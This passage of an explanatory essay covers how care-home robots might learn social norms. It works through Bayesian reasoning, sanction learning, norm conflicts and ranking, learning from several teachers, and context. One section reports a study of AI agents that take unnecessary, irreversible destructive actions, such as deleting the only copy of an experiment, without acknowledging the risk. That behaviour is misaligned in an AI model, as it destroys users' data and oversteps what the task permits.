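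This kind of learning takes a lot of experience. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the network for 50 million steps, and the whole experiment lasted about 450 million. At one step per second, 50 million steps would take 19 months, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner watched for 300 steps. The comparison is partly unfair because the network predicted sanctions well long before training ended, and the agents also had to learn from images how to move, plant and eat while inventing their norms. But part of the gap comes from the method. A learner that reasons about rules can nearly rule one out after one informative observation and apply the result in every room. A neural network changes only slightly with each example and needs examples from many kinds of situation.

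In a care home, a robot gets an example of disapproval only when an act bothers someone. It could need to break fewer norms itself if it also learned from sanctions against others. In the second game, agents that trained only on sanctions they had witnessed earned more than agents with no network, but less than agents that could use every agent's observations. A robot that learns mainly from its own reprimands, as the language models in *NormGym* did, has even fewer examples to learn from.

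A robot may also forget a norm after learning to follow it. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the network keep training, the group's rewards rose early and then fell. They suspect that once the agents had stopped offending, the network received no more examples of the offence and stopped recognising it as one. A robot that has learned to go round the armchairs should not take the lack of complaints as permission to cross again.

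Treating an unused chance to punish as approval is a bigger problem among people. The formula above is lowest when Ψ equals the share of cases that people punish. If residents object to 40% of crossings, a perfectly trained network will output 0.4. Vinitsky and colleagues set the cut-off for disapproval at 0.5, so their agent would treat crossing as approved.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A Bayesian robot can avoid this mistake by allowing for violations that nobody objects to. Suppose residents object to 40% of violations and never object when there is no norm. If the robot crosses once and nobody says anything, then

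P(norm | silence) = 0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.20

A second silent crossing lowers the probability to 0.13 and a third to 0.08. The robot therefore needs three to get below 0.1, the level at which a crossing is worthwhile for its own sake. The less often people object, the more crossings it needs:

| Violations that draw an objection | Probability of the norm after one silent crossing | Silent crossings needed to get below 0.1 | Average violations during the test, if the norm holds | Chance of hearing nothing, if the norm holds |
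|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08 | 1 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 3 | 2.0 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 7 | 4.0 | 21% |
| 10% | 0.28 | 13 | 7.5 | 25% |

The last column hardly changes because the robot always stops at about the same level of confidence. When residents are quieter, the robot annoys them more often before it reaches a conclusion, but that conclusion is no more likely to be wrong.

Trying is also less attractive when residents may stay silent. If they object to only 40% of violations and the robot crosses until somebody objects, the expected total for 20 deliveries drops from 11.3 points to about 7.3, because the robot will commit 2.5 violations on average if there is a norm. If they object to fewer than about one violation in five, the robot does better by always going round. These totals include the full 10-point penalty for each silent violation, since residents who say nothing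 may still be annoyed.

The calculation assumes that each silence is independent evidence, but the same eight people are sitting there every time. Suppose there is an even chance that they object to 80% of a robot's violations or that they never complain about a robot. The average objection rate is still 40%, and the first silent crossing again lowers the probability to 0.20. But after three silent crossings it is still 0.18, and further silence will never bring it below 0.17. By then the robot has mostly learned that these residents don't complain, so it needs another source of evidence, such as a carer who knows them.

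### Late and misdirected reactions

Some residents will say nothing at the time and complain to a carer in the evening. By then the robot has crossed the room twice, vacuumed under the table and announced the tea, so the carer's instruction to "stop bothering people in the afternoon" could refer to any of these. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by colouring each agent according to its latest work, so that others could recognise an offender afterwards. A snack robot carries no such mark, so it should log every action it was unsure about and ask the carer which one she means.

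A reaction can also be about something other than a broken norm. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that drivers honk to warn as well as to rebuke, and a driver who hears the horn may feel punished either way. In their games, agents sometimes zapped a neighbour to get at its berries. Suppose the residents are watching football, and somebody would groan at the match during 20% of crossings anyway. If they also groan at 40% of violations, hearing a groan raises the probability that the norm exists from 0.3 to only 0.53. The robot would learn much more from "Mind out!", which is unlikely to be about the match.

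### How people react when a robot breaks a norm

Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, observed people's reactions in person. Sixty participants at the University of Waterloo, aged 18 to 41, each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. They believed that every object they found would earn them two dollars. For half of them, the robot broke four norms. It rammed boxes marked "fragile", used up part of the participant's turn, made a loud noise in a laboratory that was supposed to be quiet, and finally stole a cup from the participant's bin. For the other half, it gave up whenever it could not reach an object or find it in time. Afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires:

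| Measure (possible range) | No violations | Four violations | Difference in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.7 | 12.6 | −0.5 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.6 | 14.8 | +0.8 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.6 | 35.0 | −0.5 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.9 | 17.9 | −0.3 | 0.18 |

There was no clear difference in how warm the robot seemed or in the overall experience. The result for discomfort is the strongest and the only one that would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six measures. Losing the game may also have lowered trust and enjoyment, since participants usually won when the robot behaved, but the theft often made them lose by one object. The robot's violations also looked deliberate ("Don't mind if I do, haha"), so a hesitant trial would probably do less damage. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware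 robot behavior* (2023) notes that experiments in this field have covered only specific scenarios, and a competitive game among students is very different from a care home.

The participants' behaviour shows how easily a robot could misread a reaction. Those who encountered the violations showed more anger and surprise than the others, but also more amusement. Some found even the theft funny, so a robot that took a smile for approval would have learned from them that stealing is fine.

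Participants were also not always upset by acts they considered severe. On average, they rated all four violations above the middle of the scale for severity, but only the two that affected their own chances, the lost time and the theft, above the middle for discomfort. A resident whose own view isn't blocked by the robot may therefore stay silent even if she thinks it has behaved badly towards her neighbour.

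Lawrence suggests that robots could use biofeedback to notice norm violations. Sensors on participants' hands recorded more bursts of skin conductance, a sign of arousal, during the violations than when they sat reading. For three of the four violations, the rate was about as high as when they played a fast video game. However, only 25 people produced usable data, and a robot could not tell anger from amusement by arousal alone. Residents would also have to agree to wear the sensors.

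People may excuse behaviour in a robot that they would not excuse in a person. In a study that Lawrence reviews, Korman and colleagues showed people videos of a robot jumping a queue or dropping litter. The results imply that viewers tend to dismiss such acts as unintentional or implausible. Joosse and colleagues found that people did less to compensate when a robot approached them inappropriately than when a person did. But in a study by Haring and colleagues, a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors provoked stronger reactions than a human who cheated. Perhaps people overlook clumsiness in a robot more readily than cheating.

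People only excuse what they think is wrong, so the robot shouldn't treat an excuse as permission. A resident who tells her visitor "it doesn't know any better" has more or less confirmed the norm. The robot should also use people's reactions to robots, rather than to other people, to estimate how often they object. If residents object to 40% of crossings by carers but only 10% of crossings by the robot, it needs 13 crossings of its own without an objection, rather than three.

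### Apologies and explanations

Lawrence's robot never apologised, so the experiment cannot show whether an apology would have restored trust. The robot did say "I just need a little longer" when it continued into the participant's turn, and people still reported frustration and a sense of unfairness. But it was announcing the delay more than explaining it, and no group experienced the same delay without that message.

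Chi and Malle's teaching experiment offers tentative but more hopeful evidence, since people who could correct a robot kept more trust in it after early mistakes than people who only supervised it. After a trial crossing, the robot could invite correction by asking residents, "Did I get in your way?" If residents who object say so 90% of the time when asked, a single "no" lowers the probability that the norm exists from 0.3 to 0.04. Asking also shows residents that the robot was paying attention.

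An apology before anybody has objected is less useful. It may suggest to residents who had not minded that they ought to.

### When trying is defensible

Trying an action is easiest to defend when any harm can be reversed, the stakes are low, the people affected have agreed, and the robot has no easier way to find out what it needs to know.

If a robot blocks residents' view as it passes, they get the view back once it has gone, but if it throws away a newspaper to see whether anyone minds, it may not be able to get the paper back. Designers should decide in advance which actions the robot may never try, because agents can be bad at recognising them. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs by AI agents that wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. An AI judge flagged 65 unsafe actions,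 most of which deleted or overwrote files and data. It rated all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, yet its run still counted as a success.

Unsafe actions were rare, affecting at most 65 runs (under 3%), though the count depends on the judge. Among the successful runs, one judge found 3 that included an irreversible, destructive action and the other found 14. A judge may also have been more inclined to call an action unsafe if the task did not require it, which would raise the share of unsafe actions rated unnecessary. These agents were not trying actions in the sense used here, because they were not testing whether an action was allowed. But an agent that overlooks the risk of deleting a file may also overlook the risk of trying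 an action.

An agent also learns nothing from a trial if it misses the response. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake only about one time in seven. They usually noticed it only after an error message. Rahman and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, but it is discouraging for a robot among polite people, who don't point out its mistakes.

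**Low stakes.** A trial crossing breaks even at a penalty of about 48 points, or about 20 if residents object to only 40% of violations. A designer who does not know how often people object should use a break-even figure of about 20 or lower.

**Consent.** Lawrence misled participants about the purpose of the experiment, because people who expect violations react differently. A research ethics board had approved the plan, and the researchers explained everything afterwards. A care home should not copy this arrangement, because its residents live there and cannot go home after a session as laboratory participants do. The robot, or a carer on its behalf, should tell all eight residents what it will try and how to stop it, and ask whether they agree. If a resident cannot answer, it should ask someone who knows them well. People are probably more patient with a crossing they have agreed to, which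 affects the evidence, so the robot should also ask afterwards whether they would mind it every day.

Trying an action makes more sense when the robot has no easier way to learn whether it is acceptable. If a carer knows, asking her is better, but she may not know. Few people have views about a robot crossing in front of their television until one does it, and a resident who sincerely says she won't mind may find that she does. A trial can reveal this when neither watching carers nor asking questions would. The robot could start during the adverts, when crossing blocks nothing anyone wants to see, though a good result then would be weak evidence about crossing during the news.

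## Complex, overlapping and conflicting norms

The television example has mostly involved one norm at a time, but a care-home robot has to learn many norms at once. This creates four difficulties:

- A norm may have many conditions. Crossing might be rude only while the television is on, somebody is watching and the robot is not answering a call.
- One norm may entail another. A rule against crossing while the television is on also forbids crossing during the news, so the same detour supports both rules.
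- Norms may conflict in a particular situation, as when a resident presses her call button and the only quick route to her runs in front of the screen.
- Teachers may disagree. One carer wants the robot to bring the tea while it is hot, and another wants it to wait for the adverts.

### How quickly the possibilities multiply

A few features can produce a long list of candidate norms. In the orchard simulated by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, the duty to clean the river could begin at any of seven levels of dirt, from 30% to 60%, and could apply to any of three roles, which makes 21 candidates. A duty to pay somebody, with five time limits and the same three roles, adds 15 more.

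Each candidate norm may or may not be in force, so every new candidate doubles the number of possible sets of norms. Ten candidates give 1,024 sets, 20 give about a million, and the orchard's 68 give 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion sets a second would need over 9,000 years. Assuming that at most five norms were in force would leave about 11 million sets, but a care home surely has more than five norms.

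Conditions multiply the number of candidate rules. Suppose the robot notices ten yes-or-no features of the common room, such as whether the news is on. A rule against crossing can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules about crossing alone. Allowing at most three conditions per rule reduces this to 1,161. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set a similar limit, but a learner limited to three conditions can't express a norm with four conditions as a single rule.

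Designers can also bundle conditions together. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) distinguishes norms that regulate behaviour from constitutive norms, by which one thing counts as another, and uses constitutive norms to build more abstract concepts. For example, if crossing, parking and vacuuming between an occupied armchair and a working television all count as blocking the view, the robot needs one prohibition instead of three.

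### When one rule entails another

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner updates each norm separately, so it needs only 68 updates per observation. But this shortcut, called a mean-field approximation, loses an inference that people make all the time, which statisticians call explaining away. If a resident's armchair is empty, she may be at lunch or in hospital. Once a carer hears that she is at lunch, she is much less likely to be in hospital.

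Suppose the robot considers two rules, "no crossing while the television is on" and "no crossing during the news", and gives each a prior of 0.1. It then sees six carers go round during the news. Each detour is 2.7 times as likely if crossing is forbidden at that moment. The two ways of updating give very different results:

| Conclusion | Rules updated separately | Rules updated together |
|---|---|---|
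| The television rule is in force | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| The news rule is in force | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Both are in force | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Neither is in force | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

A robot that updates the rules together compares four sets: neither rule, either one alone, or both. Either rule by itself explains all six detours, so they give the robot little reason to accept both. It is 99% sure that it may not cross during the news, but almost completely unsure about crossing during a quiz show. A robot that updates the rules separately and accepts any rule above 0.95 will accept both, so it will not ask about the quiz show.

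The same thing happens at the river. If the cleaner starts work when the river is 42% dirty, this supports both "clean above 30%" and "clean above 40%". If she starts at 32%, the 30% norm gains support, but the 40% norm doesn't lose any, because it doesn't apply at that level. The learner can therefore end up accepting both. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think the likely cause is that the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, and suggest judging the norms one by one and then combining the results.

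If the real rule is to clean above 30%, also accepting a 40% rule does little harm, because anyone who cleans above 30% also cleans above 40%. But if the real rule starts at 40%, a learner that also accepts the 30% rule will do unnecessary work. Designers could avoid some of this unnecessary work by treating the seven thresholds as one norm with an unknown threshold. Each role then has eight possibilities (seven thresholds or no duty) instead of 2⁷ = 128, and the learner can't accept two thresholds at once.

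### Rules that evidence cannot separate

More detours during the news will not tell the robot which television rule is in force. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | evidence) / P(B | evidence) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(evidence | A) / P(evidence | B)]

If rules A and B make the same behaviour equally likely, the last ratio is 1, so the robot's relative confidence in them does not change, even after a thousand detours. To tell the rules apart, it has to find a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

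A quiz show is one such situation. If the television rule holds, 73% of carers will go round during the quiz; otherwise, 27% will. Watching one carer during the quiz gives the robot 0.16 bits of information. Asking "May I cross during the quiz?" gives it almost a full bit if the answer is reliable, whereas asking about the news gives it less than 0.1 bits because it is already nearly sure of the answer. If 15 of the robot's next 20 deliveries fall during quiz shows and each permitted crossing saves 1 point, the quiz question is worth about 7.2 points. The news question is worth about 0.2 points, less than the half-point penalty for asking.

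Sometimes no such situation arises. If the television is on whenever anybody is sitting in the armchairs, the robot cannot learn by watching whether the norm is meant to protect the programme or the people. It can follow either rule without trouble until the television breaks down and the residents stay in their chairs to talk. The robot should keep both rules on its list rather than settle on the simpler one, so that it can notice when they conflict and ask.

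### Learning a deadline

Deadlines create overlapping rules too, because anyone who must answer a call button within two minutes must also answer it within five. Suppose the robot sees carers arrive after 50, 95 and 110 seconds. If the carers complied, these times rule out a one-minute deadline but fit both a two-minute and a five-minute one. The robot can still judge which of the two is more likely if it knows how carers use the time they have. If arrivals are spread evenly over the permitted time, three arrivals within two minutes favour the shorter deadline by about 16 to 1. But carers may hurry out of kindness, which would weaken the evidence.

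*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes a way to train agents to meet such obligations. A restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, adds rewards or penalties to an agent's ordinary reward. The paper's version penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance. An agent that earned points for every moment of compliance might put off finishing its task to collect more.

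Their later work uses two kinds of obligation with a deadline. An achievement obligation requires the agent to reach a goal in time, such as answering a call. A maintenance obligation requires it to keep something true throughout a period, such as staying quiet from ten at night until seven. A robot can break a maintenance obligation repeatedly in one night, so the method counts each violation.

The agent has to remember which obligations are pending, so the designers give it a small tracker for each norm. This multiplies the number of situations the agent must learn about. With ten norms and two states per tracker, each original situation becomes 1,024 separate ones.

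### When two norms conflict

Suppose a resident presses her call button during the news. If the robot crosses in front of the television, it will certainly reach her in time. If it goes round, it has a 10% chance of being late. Being late loses 40 points, and crossing loses 10. The main ways of handling conflict give different answers:

| Method | What the robot does | Does it break a norm? | What designers must supply |
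|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, with calls first | Crosses | Yes | An order of importance |
| Weighted violation costs | Goes round | Only if it is late | A cost for each norm |
| An exception for calls | Crosses | No | The exception |
| Separate objectives, with calls ranked first | Crosses | Yes | An order of importance, from which a program calculates penalties |

**Weighted norms.** Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), give each norm a weight and have the agent minimise the total weight of its violations. When it can't obey every norm, it suspends as few as possible for as short a time as possible. In the example, going round has an expected penalty of 4 points and crossing has a penalty of 10, so the robot goes round. The designers have to specify the norms and weights in advance, although Kasenberg and Scheutz later developed a way to estimate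 weights from observed behaviour. Their 2017 method discounts future violations, so a violation tomorrow matters less than the same violation today, which they admit is debatable. If the agent instead minimised its average violations over an unlimited future, temporary violations would not count at all.

**Exceptions.** A defeasible rule holds unless an exception applies. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) defines a norm as activated when its condition follows from what the agent knows, and defeated when another norm creates an exception whose condition also follows from that knowledge. In the care home, "don't cross while the television is on" is activated during the news, but "you may cross to answer a call" defeats it when the button lights up, so the robot can then cross without violating a norm. The exception applies only if the robot knows about the call.

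Exceptions are also easier to revise than a set of rewritten rules. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) notes that some earlier systems resolved conflicts by editing the norms themselves, and that long chains of edits are hard to track. A carer who adds an exception for calls leaves the original rule unchanged and can withdraw the exception later. But somebody has to think of each exception, and exceptions can conflict with one another.

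*Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, treats each norm as a separate objective. The agent learns to predict how often it will break each norm, and the designers rank the norms. A program then calculates the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking, so nobody has to find them by trial and error. Neufeld and colleagues prove that an agent that behaves optimally under these penalties minimises violations of the top norm, then of the next, and so on, though later violations count for less.

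They tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. The merchant had to reach the market before sunset and avoid dangerous areas, and the first norm took priority. Every route to the market went through at least one dangerous area. When given only the norm against dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of another, even though the route through that second area offered more to collect.

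The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though meeting the deadline was the more important norm. A larger penalty therefore doesn't mean a norm is more important, presumably because the penalty also depends on what the merchant would gain by breaking the norm and how often it could do so.

Separate forecasts also make norms easy to switch off. In another test, permission to gather wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and then obeyed the ban again. Similarly, a carer could suspend the television norm during a fire drill without retraining the robot. The main drawback is the computation, since calculating two penalties in this small world took about two and a half hours and required a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

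A more basic problem with strict ranking is that even a tiny reduction in the risk of breaking a higher norm outweighs all the lower ones. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that never leaves the garage, because avoiding collisions ranks first and any journey carries some risk of one. The snack robot would likewise cross in front of eight residents to lower its chance of being late for a call from 10% to 9.9%.

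They soften the ranking by choosing among trained agents with a score:

score = average reward as a share of the maximum + Σ b^rank × compliance

The sum covers all the norms. Compliance is 1 if the agent never breaks a norm and falls towards 0 as violations increase, and more important norms have a higher rank number. Suppose one robot complies with the top norm 99% of the time and the lower one 20% of the time, while another manages 98% and 90%. With ranks of 2 and 1 and b set to 10, the norms contribute 101 points for the first robot and 107 for the second. With b set to 100, the first robot scores higher, with 9,920 points to the second's 9,890. Increasing b brings the scoring closer to a strict ranking of the norms.

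They tried this in the game *Pac-Man*, with a duty to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points and a lower-ranked ban on eating ghosts at all. The agent could not obey both, so the best it could do was eat exactly one ghost. Agents trained with one learning algorithm failed to fulfil the duty in 3.6% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts. Agents trained with another algorithm, under the same norms and penalties, failed to fulfil the duty in 41% of games and won only 18%. A sensible way of ranking norms is not enough if the agent can't learn the behaviour.

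### Duties that begin with a violation

If a robot crosses in front of the television because answering a call matters more than keeping the view clear, it has still broken the norm against blocking the view and may owe the residents an apology. If an exception to the norm permitted the crossing, the robot has broken no norm, although a quick "excuse me" would still be polite. Duties that arise only when somebody breaks another norm are called contrary-to-duty obligations. Examples are apologising for blocking the view, returning a blanket one shouldn't have taken and mopping up tea one has spilt.

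A planner that considers only behaviour without violations struggles with these duties, because it has no guidance once a norm has been broken. Neufeld and colleagues give the duty that follows a violation its own penalty. Their merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attacked it there, it had to hand over its goods. When the experimenters forced it to keep moving towards the market, it gave up its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second. The Pac-Man agents also learned such a duty, to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost, and with the better algorithm they failed only about 3 times per 1,000 games.

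The penalty for failing to apologise should be added to the penalty for crossing. If crossing loses 10 points and failing to apologise loses another 3, an apology reduces the total loss from 13 to 10, and the robot still has good reason not to cross. If an apology instead cancelled all but half a point of the penalty, the robot would gain by crossing and apologising every time, since each crossing saves 1 point. Apologies would then work like the fines at the day-care centres in Haifa. Rewarding apologies could be even worse, because the robot might block the view just to apologise.

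Such duties are hard to learn by watching, because the robot sees people carry them out only after somebody breaks a norm. If carers cross on 5% of their trips, the robot gets about five chances in 100 trips to learn what they do afterwards. But an apology can also reveal the original norm. A visitor's crossing on its own lowered the norm's probability from 0.3 to 0.07. If people apologise for half of the forbidden crossings but only 2% of the permitted ones, seeing her cross and apologise raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.64.

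### Explicit norms or learned rewards

Most of these methods need norms in a form that a program can rank or revise. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, argue that robots should learn such explicit norms instead of a reward that merely reflects them. Their case rests on several claims:

1. People expect a robot to justify what it does. A robot with explicit norms can point to them ("I had to pay before leaving the store"), but a robot with only a learned reward cannot.
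2. A learned reward can't represent a conflict between norms. It only makes one action score higher than another.
3. Many different rewards fit the same behaviour, so finding one that fits does not reveal the norms.
4. An agent that learns from reward breaks norms while it is learning.

Their own learner infers norms cautiously by watching others. It treats an action as obligatory if everyone it has seen in a particular situation took it, and as permitted if only some did. It treats all other actions as forbidden until it has evidence to the contrary. It then learns the task using only the obligatory and permitted actions.

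They tested it in a simulated supermarket. After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, the learner had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had something to learn. It completed the task nearly every time from the start and broke no norms, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do as well. On the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could break more than 50 norms in one early attempt. A second algorithm compared two shopping trips and inferred that shoppers must get a basket, pick up goods, pay and leave.

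The clean record depended on clean demonstrations. The demonstrator was an agent that the researchers had trained with penalties for breaking norms, so somebody had already written the norms down. The simulation was also fully predictable. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that if an action can go wrong, the learner may end up in a situation it has never seen demonstrated and not know what to do. They also concede that an action it calls obligatory may only be the best choice, not a required one. In the care home, it might decide that everyone must pass to the left of a potted plant because no carer had ever passed to the right. This is an extreme form of over-learning, although this learner would correct itself after seeing one carer pass on the right.

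Defenders of learned rewards can reply that nobody can write down every norm. Even Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, who favour explicit rules, accept that some practices are better learned as habits. The claim about conflict also applies only to a single reward. A robot that learns a separate reward from each teacher can represent the conflict between them, as the method in the next section does. The point about justification is harder to answer, since a resident could not tell from a list of learned weights why the robot had crossed.

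*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its system explores, imitates an expert and infers constraints that people can read. It adds these to the agent's reward as penalties and can later learn exceptions to them. It might first learn "don't cross while the television is on" and later add "unless somebody has rung", without anyone listing either rule beforehand.

### Teachers who disagree

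Suppose one carer always shows the robot how to bring the tea quickly, and another always shows it how to keep out of the residents' view. A robot that assumed they shared one set of priorities would misread at least one of them. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, offer an early answer, which works in two stages:

1. The system learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations.
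2. It then learns how much weight to give each reward. It repeatedly shows a person two examples of its behaviour and asks which is better, updates its beliefs about the weights, and continues training.

If r₁ and r₂ list how well each example scores under each reward, and w is the list of weights, the system assumes that

P(the person prefers example 1) = exp(w · r₁) / [exp(w · r₁) + exp(w · r₂)]

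where w · r₁ is the weighted total for example 1. It looks for pairs for which even the less informative answer would rule out many possible weights. Two examples that both bring hot tea and both block the view would teach it little. It would learn more by comparing hot tea and a blocked view with lukewarm tea and a clear one.

In one simulation, an agent delivered packages in a world that also contained dirty tiles, fragile vases and people who needed help. One expert demonstrated helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. After a simulated judge answered 25 comparisons, the agent's behaviour usually came close to whatever balance of delivering, helping and cleaning the judge preferred. Even with 30% of the answers replaced by random ones, the system matched the judge's preferences slightly better than a version that chose its comparisons at random and got only accurate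 answers.

In a simpler test with one expert, Peschl and colleagues' agent had to rescue six people and spend any remaining time fighting a fire. After 25 comparisons, it rescued 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. Even after 1,000 comparisons, a method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone rescued 5.6 people and spent only 12 steps on the fire. However, Peschl and colleagues' agent started with demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire, so it had much less to learn.

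A simulated judge answered every question in these tests. The method also relies on one person to settle the trade-off, and in a care home that person would be deciding for both carers and all eight residents. The method may also treat two people as disagreeing when the robot has only missed a condition that affects the norm. If the first carer works mornings, when the television is off, and the second works evenings, they may agree completely. The robot should check whether the time of day explains the difference before it looks for a compromise.

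Behaviour that the experts share is difficult to change afterwards. In another test, the judge deliberately preferred whichever example broke more vases, yet the agent broke fewer as training went on, because both experts' rewards discouraged breaking them. This protects the vases from a malicious judge. But if both carers always went behind the armchairs to avoid a loose rug that is no longer there, the residents might be unable to teach the robot to take the shorter way, however often they said they preferred it.

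## Norms that vary with setting, group and culture

Norms depend on the place as well as the time of day. Sarathy and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a jogging path and a boardroom, and asked them to type what one is supposed to do, allowed to do and not allowed to do there. For each of eight scenes, the researchers listed the seven actions that people named most often. In these lists, 95% of the actions one is supposed to do and 84% of the permitted actions appeared for only one scene. The researchers give no such figure for prohibited actions. When another 360 people judged a fixed list of actions in the same scenes, 91% allowed walking in the library, but only 32% allowed it in the boardroom.

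The 95% and 84% figures probably understate how many norms carry over from one place to another. Someone who sees a picture of a boardroom names the norms specific to boardrooms and is unlikely to mention general ones, such as not hitting people.

Some norms do carry over between situations, and *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) suggests which. The study surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Some participants also chose whether a disapproving person would mainly see each act as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Whether people called an act vulgar depended mostly on the behaviour itself, and the situation accounted for only 9% of the variation. The situation accounted for 60% of the variation in whether they called an act inconsiderate, and 79% for senseless.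 So a robot that learns not to swear in the dining room can assume that the same rule applies in the corridor. But it has to learn room by room when not to cross in front of people, because doing so is inconsiderate only if they are looking at something.

### Recognising the context

A robot has to recognise the context before it can apply a norm, and a mistake about the context can lead straight to a violation. Suppose a chaplain sometimes holds a short service in the common room. The armchairs are in their usual places, and the robot thinks there is a 95% chance that this is an ordinary afternoon and a 5% chance that it is a service. Serving tea now gains 1 point on either kind of afternoon, but interrupting a service loses 40. A robot that picks the likeliest context and applies its norms will roll in with the tea. It should instead average over the contexts:

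P(violation) = sum over all contexts of P(context) × P(the action is forbidden in that context)

This gives 0.05, so serving has an expected score of 1 − 0.05 × 40 = −1, and the robot should wait at the door. It could also ask "Is there a service on?", which any visitor can answer without knowing the home's norms.

A robot that mistakes its context also learns norms less accurately. Sarathy and colleagues' simulated agent with an unreliable sense of location learned an interval of 0.45 to 0.67 for walking in the library and 0.33 to 0.55 for walking in the boardroom. It barely distinguished the two rooms, although people's answers were 59 percentage points apart. Their method lets designers give less weight to evidence gathered when the agent is unsure where it is. A care-home robot should likewise give less weight to what it sees from a doorway, where it may be unsure which room it is in.

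### Learning a new room without forgetting the last

If the robot keeps its norms as a list, each with its context, adding a rule for the garden doesn't change the rules for the dining room. A neural network stores everything in the same set of numbers, so training it on the garden can overwrite what it learned about the dining room. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the attempt to learn from a series of new situations without forgetting earlier ones.

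Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, tried this with 2,000 computer-generated images of a Pepper robot, half of them in a home and the rest in five office spaces, including a hallway and a meeting room. For each image, about three people had rated nine robot actions, such as vacuuming, carrying drinks and starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The system met the six places one after another and learned to predict the ratings:

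1. It splits each image into two. One version shows the room, with boxes covering the people, pets and robots. Ten decoy boxes make it harder to tell where the people were. The other version shows only the people, pets and robots, on a blank background.
2. One network processes the room and a second processes the people. The system then combines their results to predict the nine ratings.
3. It keeps 60 old images, shared about equally among the places it has seen, and mixes them with the new ones during training. When it reaches the sixth place, it has about 12 images from each of the other five.

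Forgetting, in the last column, is the average rise in error on earlier places after the system has trained on later ones:

| Training | Error (points) | Correlation with people's ratings | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split images, old images kept | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Split images, none kept | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Whole images, old images kept | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Whole images, none kept | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
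| Whole images, all places at once | 0.75 | 0.58 | – |

Keeping old images reduced forgetting more than splitting them did. Splitting lowered the error by only 0.01, less than the variation between repeated runs, and did not lower the error when the system could train on all the places at once. The order of the places made little difference. Forgetting was mild even without precautions, perhaps because five of the six places were offices.

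A system can evidently get a fairly low error without telling good actions from bad ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model that had no training on these images, had an error of 0.84, although its answers hardly followed people's ratings (a correlation of 0.22). Karpinski and colleagues also tested only predictions about synthetic scenes, not a robot's behaviour in real ones.

Equal shares at least protect places the robot rarely visits. A care home might keep more images from places where mistakes are serious, such as the bathroom doors, but those are also the images residents would least want a robot to store.

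### What language models already know

A robot can start with some knowledge of social norms, because people have written a great deal about how to behave. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could predict people's average ratings of 555 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, such as laughing at a job interview. The ratings came from 555 Americans, who each judged 50 combinations on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any participant did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

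The comparison favours the models because they had to predict the average rating, while each person gave their own. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. Their reply seems fair for reading in church, but less so for flirting on a bus.

The models also made some large mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people's average rating was 6.4, and it rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.0, while people's average was 7.7. Different models tended to make the same mistakes, so a robot can't rely on a second model to catch them. Even in America, a good estimate of what Americans think on average is only a starting point for working out what eight residents think.

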